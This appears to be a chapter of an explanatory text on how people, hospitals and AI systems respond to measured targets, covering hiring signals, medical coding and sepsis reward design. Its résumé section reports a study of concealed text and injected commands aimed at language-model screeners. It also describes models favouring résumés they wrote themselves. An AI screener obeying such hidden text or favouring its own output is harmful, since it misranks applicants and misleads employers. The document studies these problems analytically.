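With unequal costs, the centre makes at least 20 mistakes whatever pass mark it sets. It can only choose between passing unqualified people who can afford coaching and failing qualified people who can't. Hardt and colleagues had proved that an employer can get close to the best achievable accuracy for a broad class of cost functions, including the price of books. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) points out that this result does not hold when groups have different costs.

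### Real improvement and mere show

In that game, any change an applicant makes is a kind of cheating, since the right decision depends only on the original application. But an applicant who hears that a call centre tests product knowledge might learn about the products. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule encourages people to improve and when it encourages them only to look better.

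Their main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, students will cheat, because an hour of cheating earns more than an hour of studying. If both count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying still earns 3, so students will study even though the teacher hasn't made cheating any harder.

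This does not always work. Suppose an hour of studying added only 1 point to each. A student could get the same result from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and would have 20 minutes left to raise both grades further. No way of weighting the grades would then make anyone study. In general, the teacher can get students to put all their effort into studying only if

$$\frac{\text{test points from studying}}{\text{test points from cheating}} + \frac{\text{homework points from studying}}{\text{homework points from copying}} \ge 1,$$

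where each quantity is the gain per hour. The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that complicated scoring formulas don't help here. If any rule that rewards higher scores can encourage a particular mix of effort, then a simple weighted sum can.

The same reasoning applies to a call centre that scores applicants on a cover letter and an interview. Reading about the job helps with both, while copying a letter from the internet helps only with the letter. But the balance depends on how productive each kind of effort is, which language models have abruptly changed. If cheating and copying became ten times as productive in the first case, the sum would fall from 4/3 to about 0.13.

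### Why a costly signal carries information

Cover letters could help employers identify good applicants even for jobs that involve no writing. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, defines a signal as a characteristic that applicants can change, such as their education. A signal can separate good applicants from others only if the good ones can acquire it more easily. If it is equally hard for everyone to acquire, everyone will make the same choice and the employer will learn nothing from it.

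In Spence's numerical example, education has no effect on productivity. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Reaching 1.5 units raises a worker's pay by 1. It would cost the less productive workers 1.5, so they get no education, but it costs the more productive workers only 0.75, so they get the 1.5 units. The employer then finds that educated workers are more productive and has no reason to change the pay scale. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would separate the two groups in the same way.

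If the price of education fell to a tenth for everyone, the less productive workers would all get educated, because they would pay 0.15 to gain 1. The employer would soon notice that education no longer identified the more productive workers. Similarly, a tailored cover letter used to take time and some understanding of the job, but a language model can now produce one in seconds.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

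Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them, has detailed records from before and after this change. Each bid includes a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they attracted. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely each engaged with the job. They also measured how long freelancers took to apply after opening a job post.

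Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had reason to value tailoring, because freelancers who took more time wrote better-tailored proposals, and these freelancers were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired.

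For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted five-star ratings. Time spent on a proposal still predicted them, but employers cannot see it. Proposals from the site's own AI writing tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals in the earlier period, and the AI-written proposals that took longer tended to score lower. Scores varied more than before, but the differences were much less useful to employers for identifying who would do good work.

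Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal completely by modelling the earlier market and removing the proposals from it. In this simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation was a poor substitute for proposals, since it and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able freelancers also tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when competition shifted to price. Employers still gained very slightly, because wages fell by 5%. The total benefit to both sides fell by only 1%, but most of the harm fell on good freelancers.

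*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied the launch of the site's writing tool in April 2023, using data on 5.8 million bids over eight months. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't tell who had used it. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool, but also by 36% for the rest, so freelancers who still wrote their own proposals got less credit for tailoring them. Employers turned to work histories instead, and the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%.

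Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or that freelancers completed. The simulation predicted a 5% fall in wages, but the two results do not really contradict each other, because freelancers used the tool for only about one bid in six, whereas the simulation removed the signal entirely. Who gets hired could also have changed while the totals stayed stable, but Cui and colleagues could not check this directly because they had no measure of ability. The 19% and 14% are best read as estimates of what might happen on this site if written signals were lost completely, and even in 2024 employers still paid for tailoring.

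Other employers may have less information about applicants to rely on. The shift towards work histories and reputation scores may hurt newcomers, because someone applying for a first job has no reviews.

Employers on Freelancer.com began to discount tailored letters within a month of the tool's launch. A trained model would not make this adjustment by itself. If the call centre's model was trained on letters written in 2020, it will keep giving tailoring the same weight until someone retrains it. Retraining requires supervisors' scores for people who applied with the new tools, and those scores take a year to arrive.

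### Hidden text

Some applicants hide text in their résumés that software will read but a person won't see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for such text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained only concealed qualifications, such as lists of skills, rather than commands telling a model to favour the applicant, which security researchers have mostly worried about.

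The practice is older than screening by language models, because hidden skills could also fool a keyword search. In the collection that went back furthest, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about such tricks caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they have no direct evidence for either.

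They describe 1% as a conservative lower bound, which seems too confident. Their manual checks suggested that about 14% of the résumés their main detector flagged were innocent, so the true share could be lower. It could also be much higher. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that had passed both detectors, but a sample that small could easily miss a practice found in 1% of résumés.

Even if only 1% of applicants used hidden text, it could matter to an employer that hires only the very top of a ranking. At the call centre, that would be 20 of the 2,000 applicants. If hidden text reliably put them at the top, they would take half of the 40 jobs.

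### When a model judges a model's writing

Applicants may be able to gain an advantage without hiding anything. For *Humanless Resources?* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. It created ten identical job listings and sent each one the same CV under a different test name. The scores varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria the variation was large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. The group then sent a CV that ChatGPT had written from the job description. It scored higher than the human-written CV, even though it didn't name any employers or universities.

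The test used too few CVs to show how common these faults are. The reason for the higher scores is also unclear, because the ChatGPT version reused the wording of the job description, and software that looks for matching words would score such a CV higher whoever wrote it.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested a more surprising explanation, that language models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. Each model wrote a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents, then chose between its summary and the original. After adjusting for the quality of the writing, Xu and colleagues found a bias of 67% to 82% for the major models. The figure is the difference between two probabilities, so at 82% a model would pick its own summary 91% of the time and an equally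 good human one 9% of the time. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were less consistent.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The effect in practice is probably smaller, because the experiment gave the models only two short summaries, without a job description or the rest of the résumé, and used models from around 2024. But the more recent *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) still reports a preference that does not depend on the candidate's quality. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changed how résumés looked and read without changing the applicant's competence, and found that AI-polished prose was among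 the changes with the most erratic effects on the results.

Xu and colleagues reduced models' bias towards résumés they had written by 17% to 63%, depending on the model. They did this by telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or by taking a majority vote that included smaller models, which are worse at recognising their own writing. Employers who do nothing about the bias give applicants a reason to find out which model they use. Finding out takes almost no effort and has no bearing on whether an applicant can do the job.

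### What employers can do

Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping the rule secret works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from who gets accepted. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Partial secrecy can also cause mistakes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies applicants who have to estimate the rule from whatever examples they can find. In the coaching example, suppose the centre secretly raised the mark to 52 but applicants still believed it was 50. The people at 48 and 49 would buy enough coaching to reach 50 and would still fail. The people at 50 and 51 would see no need for coaching and would also fail, although they were qualified. Secrecy works best when applicants have no idea what the employer is looking for, but an employer can hardly advertise a job without telling them something about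 that.

Employers could instead ask for something that takes more effort than a letter. By Spence's argument, this helps only if the effort comes more easily to people who would be good at the job. An application fee would not work, because it would deter applicants who are poor rather than those who would be bad at the job. Even a signal that does work may not provide enough useful information to justify the effort. Suppose the two kinds of worker in Spence's example are equally common. Without any signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the signal, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones get 2 but spend 0.75 on education, leaving them with 1.25, so both groups are worse off. Autor concludes in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, lecture notes from MIT, that a market can produce too much information. The simulated loss of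 only 1% on Freelancer.com suggests that cover letters there were barely worth writing, at least for the market as a whole.

Work samples are more promising. If the call centre has applicants handle a few supervised practice calls, the best way to prepare is to get better at handling calls. The main difficulty is time, since testing 2,000 applicants for twenty minutes each would take about 670 hours. The centre would therefore still want to cut the list first. If letters no longer carry any information, it might as well draw 200 names at random from those who meet the basic requirements. Suppose practice calls predict performance as well as structured interviews do, with a correlation of 0.42. Hiring the best 40 of those 200 would then gain about 0.59 standard deviations of performance, compared with 1.02 for testing everyone, but would require only a tenth of the testing. Samples that applicants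 complete at home are less reliable because a language model may do the work, though this matters less if employees will use one on the job.

Much of this adaptation is arguably not gaming. People have always asked friends to check their applications, and someone who hides a list of skills in an application may have those skills, although the hiding is harder to defend. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, cited by Cui and colleagues, found that an older tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped job seekers get hired, and their employers were no less satisfied.

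The objection holds for only some kinds of help. Before language models, employers in Galdin and Silbert's data paid more for freelancers whose proposals showed that they had read and understood the job. They paid no measurable premium for general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone. A tool that fixes a coder's grammar therefore hides little that an employer wanted to know, and it may stop a good coder from losing work over bad spelling. But if a tool writes a proposal that falsely suggests the coder has thought about the job, employers lose the information they were reading the proposal to find.

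## How hospitals and insurers respond to medical targets

A hospital that faces a target can change the care itself, whereas a freelancer who lets a tool write a proposal changes only what the employer reads. The hospital may improve care by treating people sooner or more safely. It may also record the same care differently (re-labelling) or avoid patients who would worsen its figures. Any of these can raise the score, so it's impossible to tell from the score alone which one happened.

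### Measured and unmeasured duties

A hospital that keeps honest records and turns nobody away can still do harm by concentrating on a target. Holmstrom and Milgrom set out the standard economic model of this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), where they wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their staff respond strongly to bonuses.

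In a simple version, a health service measures how promptly a hospital treats people but not how carefully. Let $t_1$ be the staff's extra effort on promptness and $t_2$ their extra effort on care, both compared with what they would do if nobody paid a bonus. The effort costs them

$$C(t_1,t_2) = \tfrac12 t_1^2 + \tfrac12 t_2^2 + k\,t_1 t_2,$$

where $k$ is between −1 and 1. It is positive if the two duties compete, for example because the same nurses do both. If the service pays a bonus of $b$ per unit of promptness, the staff maximise $b\,t_1 - C$ by choosing

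$$t_1 = \frac{b}{1-k^2}, \qquad t_2 = -\frac{k\,b}{1-k^2}.$$

Each unit of promptness that the bonus buys therefore takes $k$ units of effort away from care. Let a unit of promptness be worth $P$ to patients and a unit of care $Q$. After subtracting the staff's costs, the best bonus is

$$b^* = \frac{P-kQ}{1+r\sigma^2(1-k^2)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the random variation in the measure and $r$ is how much the staff dislike unpredictable pay. The service should pay no bonus if $P \le kQ$, which means that the promptness gained is worth no more than the care lost. (If $P$ is smaller than $kQ$ the formula even recommends a fine for promptness, which few health services would try.)

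Suppose a unit of promptness is worth $P=1$, a unit of care is worth $Q=1.5$, and each extra unit of promptness reduces care by $k$ units. If $k=0.8$, the lost care is worth 1.2, which is more than the promptness is worth, so there should be no bonus. If $k=0.2$, the lost care is worth only 0.3, and the best bonus with a perfect measure is 0.7. Measuring promptness more accurately justifies a larger bonus in the second case but makes no difference in the first. If prompt treatment makes careful treatment easier, $k$ is negative and a bonus for promptness improves both.

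### Waiting times in England

England's National Health Service rated its hospital and ambulance trusts annually from zero to three stars between 2001 and 2005. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, many of them for waiting times, and chief executives of failing trusts could lose their jobs. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported results with what auditors and inspectors had found.

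The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Some of the methods were dubious. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when the government measured waits. Some left patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to under eight minutes, the target for life-threatening calls.

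Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. In the model's terms, $k$ was large, and the follow-up appointments were worth more than the faster first appointments.

Later studies are more favourable to the targets. Scotland offers a comparison because it had a similar health service but did not punish managers in the same way for missing waiting targets. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) found that English waits fell relative to Scottish ones, without apparent harm to the other aspects of care they could measure. The writer Nicholas Timmins, in a passage that the London School of Economics reproduces, says there is "no doubt" the approach worked.

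*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) studied the four-hour target. An unusual number of patients left emergency departments just before the four hours were up. The researchers estimated what the pattern would have been without the target, and calculated that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their deaths by 14%. Doctors also admitted more people to hospital, which raised costs, but the researchers thought the shorter waits saved the lives. If so, $k$ may have been negative in emergency departments, and abolishing the target could have led to more deaths.

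### Readmissions in the United States

The American programme to reduce readmissions is harder to judge. Medicare announced it in 2010, and in October 2012 began to cut payments to hospitals where more patients than expected came back within 30 days. The programme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) reports that readmissions for these conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015.

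One dispute is over the "expected" number of readmissions, which depends on which illnesses a hospital records. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of them with recorded kidney disease. Of those 200, 30% are readmitted, compared with 15% of the rest, which makes 180 readmissions. The hospital then starts recording very mild kidney disease in another 200 patients, whose real chance of readmission is 15%. The old formula now gives an expected 400 × 30% + 600 × 15% = 210 readmissions. The hospital still has 180, so it looks 14% better than expected, although only its records have changed.

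Hospitals across the country could also appear to improve without cheating. Around the start of the readmissions programme, Medicare's electronic claims began to accept more diagnoses per patient, so patients could look sicker on paper. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) found in *Health Affairs* that allowing for this change cut the apparent fall in risk-adjusted readmissions by 48%.

Hospitals can also place returning patients "under observation", which may include a night in hospital but does not count as an admission. Zuckerman and colleagues found that observation stays within 30 days of discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. However, the hospitals where these stays rose most were not the ones where readmissions fell most, which is evidence against hospitals deliberately substituting observation for readmission. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019) reported in the *BMJ* that total returns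 to hospital, including emergency visits, rose slightly between 2012 and 2015. Part of the fall in readmissions was probably real, but patients may not have needed hospital care any less.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* looked for changes in monthly readmission and death trends to assess whether some patients died because hospitals were reluctant to readmit them. After the program was announced, pneumonia readmissions, which had been flat, began to fall by about 0.6 percentage points a year. Deaths in the 30 days after discharge were already rising by about 0.06 percentage points a year, and this trend did not change significantly.

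*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* instead compared deaths with projections from the years before the programme. Among white patients with heart failure, mortality was 0.67 percentage points higher than projected, on a base of 8.56%. The excess among Black patients with heart failure was 0.30 points, which could easily have been due to chance. Pneumonia deaths matched the projections in both groups, but a 2018 study in *JAMA* by Wadhera and colleagues found increased mortality for both heart failure and pneumonia.

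These studies lack a good comparison group because the programme reached most American hospitals at once. If hospitals stopped admitting milder cases, the remaining patients would be sicker and would die more often even with the same care. A small rise in heart-failure deaths is plausible, but nobody has shown that the penalties caused it.

### Turning patients away

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons can often see that a patient is frail in ways the records miss. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared Medicare patients in these two states with those in other states. Surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients, and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest.

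If an insurer paid the same amount for every birth, hospitals would lose money on complicated ones and have a reason to send those women elsewhere. Paying more for patients with recorded complications weakens that incentive but gives hospitals a reason to record more complications. Abolishing the higher payments would therefore reduce re-labelling, but hospitals might avoid more of the patients who are expensive to treat.

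### Payment by recorded severity

American insurers usually pay for a hospital stay according to its diagnosis-related group, a category based mostly on the patient's main illness and treatment. Many categories have a more expensive version for patients with a second diagnosis that counts as a complication. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. It looked closely at anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, which can move a birth into a more expensive category. The table separates hospitals where the recorded rate of this anaemia grew by more than 30% from the rest.

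| Hospitals | Births with recorded anaemia, 2022 | Births with recorded anaemia, 2025 | Births with a transfusion, 2022 | Births with a transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth above 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues, who were working for the insurers, take the nearly flat transfusion rates as a sign that the women were no sicker. The rates suggest this but don't prove it, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron instead of a transfusion. The fast-growing hospitals also started well below the others, so about half of their increase could come from making diagnoses they used to miss, but that cannot explain why they ended at 12.3%.

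An audit provides stronger evidence for one hospital system, where recorded anaemia rose from 2.9% of maternity admissions to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. But an insurer carried out the audit and chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country.

The insurers suspect that AI tools that search patients' records for billable diagnoses are contributing to higher costs. By September 2026 their association estimated the extra cost to its members at $942 million over two years, LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The companies that sell the tools reply that the tools correct years of under-documentation. The evidence against AI in the March analysis is mostly timing, because the analysis did not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used, as Digital Health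 Insights points out. Severity coding was also rising long before these tools existed.

Hospitals say that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that the population is ageing and that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It also cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it describes as a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index uses hospitals' own diagnosis codes, so more aggressive coding could also explain the rise.

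The AHA also accuses insurers of upcoding, or exaggerated coding. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses. The AHA cites a 2025 estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. In August 2026 the home-health company Monogram agreed to pay $2.4 million to settle allegations of inflated diagnosis codes (Mukherjee, 2026, *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*).

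### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. Unlike the insurers' analysis, this study identified which doctors had a scribe. It compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change in colleagues' billing over the same weeks.

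Doctors who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units a week, the units Medicare uses to price doctors' services. That is worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. Part of the gain came from seeing 0.8 more patients a week, and they also billed slightly more per visit. Insurers did not reject more of their claims. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and the study could not establish whether the higher bills reflected more care, better records or exaggeration.

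Companies that sell scribes report larger gains. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the American health-technology institute PHTI on a workshop with hospitals and insurers, cites a gain of $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco figure. The $1,004 figure comes from a case study of one vendor's customer.

AI scribes do not always lead doctors to record more diagnoses. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, doctors recorded a depression-related code in 9% of visits with an AI scribe, compared with 12% of visits with a human scribe and 12% with none. They prescribed antidepressants at about the same rate in all three groups.

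Some insurers have begun to cut bills automatically. In October 2025 Cigna started paying many claims for complex visits one level lower unless the notes clearly justified the higher level, as Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) describe in *Policy brief*. PHTI warns that such cuts may hurt clinics without AI tools, which are more often small and rural and never had the extra income from those tools. It also points out that even perfectly accurate coding would raise spending at current prices. Workshop participants generally favoured adjusting the prices, which would let doctors keep the better records.

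### Predicting how long patients need care

Insurers also set their own targets. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need, such as rehabilitation after a fall, by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, says in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

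Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the algorithm to deny care in breach of its insurance contracts. UnitedHealth has said that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps inform carers and families about what a patient may need. The court dismissed some claims but let the contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the company kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true. In October 2026 the Texas attorney general was also investigating UnitedHealth over denied care (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*).

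The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many news stories and posts describe this as a 90% error rate for the algorithm. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among everyone else could be much lower. It could also be high, since many of these patients were too ill to fight an insurer. PHTI reports that across Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appeal 12% of denials and win 82% of those appeals, so insurers or reviewers later reverse about a tenth of all denials.

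The reported 1% target would be a problem even if every prediction were the correct average for patients with similar records. Those patients recover at different speeds, and the ones who need longer than average would lose days of care. The target would also make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If staff end a stay on the predicted day, the prediction will look right in the records, and a new model trained on those records will learn to repeat it.

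### Learning from these records

How hospitals meet their targets affects their records, and therefore any model trained on those records. Real improvement causes the fewest problems because the records are still accurate, though older ones describe worse care than patients now get. But a model given only the Bristol eye hospital's waiting times for new patients would rate the hospital highly even though people were losing their sight.

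Re-labelling changes what a diagnosis means from one hospital or year to the next. A model trained to predict recorded anaemia after childbirth might mostly learn which hospitals test for and record it most thoroughly. Obermeyer and colleagues preferred the number of chronic conditions to cost as a label, but that number has the same weakness, because it can rise when a hospital buys better coding software even if its patients are no sicker. Laboratory results are safer labels where they exist, because a haemoglobin reading does not depend on what the hospital decides to bill.

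When surgeons avoid patients, those patients never appear in the data, which brings back the problem of selective labels. A model trained on the New York and Pennsylvania surgeons' records could underestimate how dangerous the operation is for the frail patients they turned away.

Death is harder to re-label than a diagnosis, so survival is an attractive target for a treatment model, even though it leaves out a lot. The follow-up period also matters, because a model rewarded only for survival to discharge could score well by sending dying patients home. Before the readmission programme began, deaths in hospital were falling among Medicare's pneumonia patients, while deaths in the month after discharge were rising.

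## Setting a reward for sepsis treatment

Most researchers who design systems to treat sepsis, the condition in the intensive-care example, start by basing the reward on survival. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure stays too low even after the patient has received fluid. Over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on the safety of such systems.

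Doctors raise blood pressure with fluid, given through a drip, and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood, but too much fluid can fill the lungs and harm the kidneys. Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg and given fluid before vasopressors. They still disagree about the target and the balance between the two treatments.

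In most studies, a system chooses a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor every four hours, based on about 48 facts about the patient, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. Each drug has five dose levels, which makes 25 combinations. Level 0 means none, and each of the other four levels covers a quarter of the doses that doctors gave. Grouping doses this way loses some detail. In the data for *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the top level covers everything above 520 ml of fluid in four hours, so 600 ml and three litres count as the same action.

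### The AI Clinician

The best-known early system is the AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, cites evidence that doctors' usual doses were suboptimal and probably harmed some patients. The team trained the system on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. They sorted each four-hour block of a patient's record into one of 750 states and estimated how often each combination of fluid and vasopressor doses led from one state to another. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The resulting policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors had given, and the researchers estimated that its expected reward was higher than that of the doctors' own policy.

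Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the original study's figures showed a policy of never giving either treatment also scoring higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs.

The cause lies in how researchers judge a policy that nobody has tried on patients. The AI Clinician's designers used a form of importance sampling, which gives most weight to past patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. The basic version estimates the policy's value as

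$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $R_n$ is patient $n$'s total reward, and the fraction compares how likely the new policy and the doctors were to choose dose $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If the new policy always recommends one particular dose in each state, a single mismatch makes a patient's weight zero. Suppose doctors choose the recommended dose 70% of the time at every step. Only about 1% of patients with 13 steps will match throughout.

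Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who included some of the AI Clinician's designers, measured the severity of this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained a similar policy on the same database. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps instead of the usual 13. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose, only 167 patients had any weight.

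A policy of never treating anyone scores well under this method because it is judged only on patients whom doctors left untreated, and they were generally less ill. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave the same explanation in their reply to Jeter, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They added that their own policy gave plenty of vasopressor, so its score could not have come from untreated patients. This is a fair answer to the specific charge, but there is little reason to trust the other rankings of a method that can rank withholding treatment above ordinary care.

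Other methods have different faults. One method is to build a statistical model of how patients respond and use it to predict how they would fare under the new policy. Gottesman and colleagues' model put the value of their policy at about 70, even though a value of 50 would have meant that nobody died. The methods can also contradict each other. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Gemini-3-Flash a simulator of patients' responses to help it choose doses. By one estimate, the simulator lowered the value of the language model's decisions from 8.17 to 4.05, but by another, it raised the value from 9.09 to 10.01.

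The records can distort training as well as evaluation. Doctors give the most treatment to the sickest patients, who often die anyway, so heavy treatment looks harmful. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found that this pattern biased learned policies against aggressive treatment. Gottesman and colleagues saw policies recommend minimal treatment for patients with severe organ failure, because the records included almost no such patients who had died untreated. Adjusting for severity of illness helps only as far as the records measure it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) still calls this the core problem in learning from such data.

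### Ninety days or four hours

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the reward. Fluid and vasopressors act on blood pressure within minutes or hours, and a system rewarded only for survival at 90 days may never learn this effect. The policy they reconstructed recommended neither treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low pressure. Komorowski and colleagues correctly replied that this was one patient and a different model, trained on a small part of their data. But it is still hard to learn the effect of each treatment, because a stay can include 18 decisions and the survival reward gives them all a single score.

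In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also defended using survival as the reward. They cited trials in which aiming for better blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival, much as suppressing extra heartbeats did in the CAST trial. They noted that experienced doctors warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". They also said the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients.

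Researchers also disagree about when to measure survival. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, prefer survival to the end of intensive care, because a system should be judged only on what it can control. If a patient dies 60 days after leaving, a 90-day reward might wrongly teach the system that stabilising that patient was a mistake. But the shorter period ignores deaths soon after patients leave intensive care.

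### Rewards written by hand

Many researchers have tried to get the benefits of both by adding small rewards along the way. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used two measures of a patient's condition. The SOFA score rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, so it runs from 0 to 24. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. If $\Delta S$ is the change in the SOFA score over four hours and $\Delta L$ is the change in lactate, the reward for that step is

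$$r = -0.025\,u \;-\; 0.125\,\Delta S \;-\; 2\tanh(\Delta L),$$

where $u$ is 1 if the SOFA score stays the same and above zero, and 0 otherwise. The function tanh roughly follows small changes but levels off at 1 and −1. At the end, the system gets +15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not.

If a patient's SOFA score falls from 10 to 9 and lactate falls from 4 to 3 mmol/L, the reward is 0.125 for the first improvement and $2\tanh(1) = 1.52$ for the second. A one-unit fall in lactate therefore counts as much as a fall of about 12 points in the SOFA score, which would require three organ systems to go from complete failure to normal. Even a fall of 0.1 in lactate, which might be measurement error, counts as much as a fall of 1.6 points in the SOFA score.

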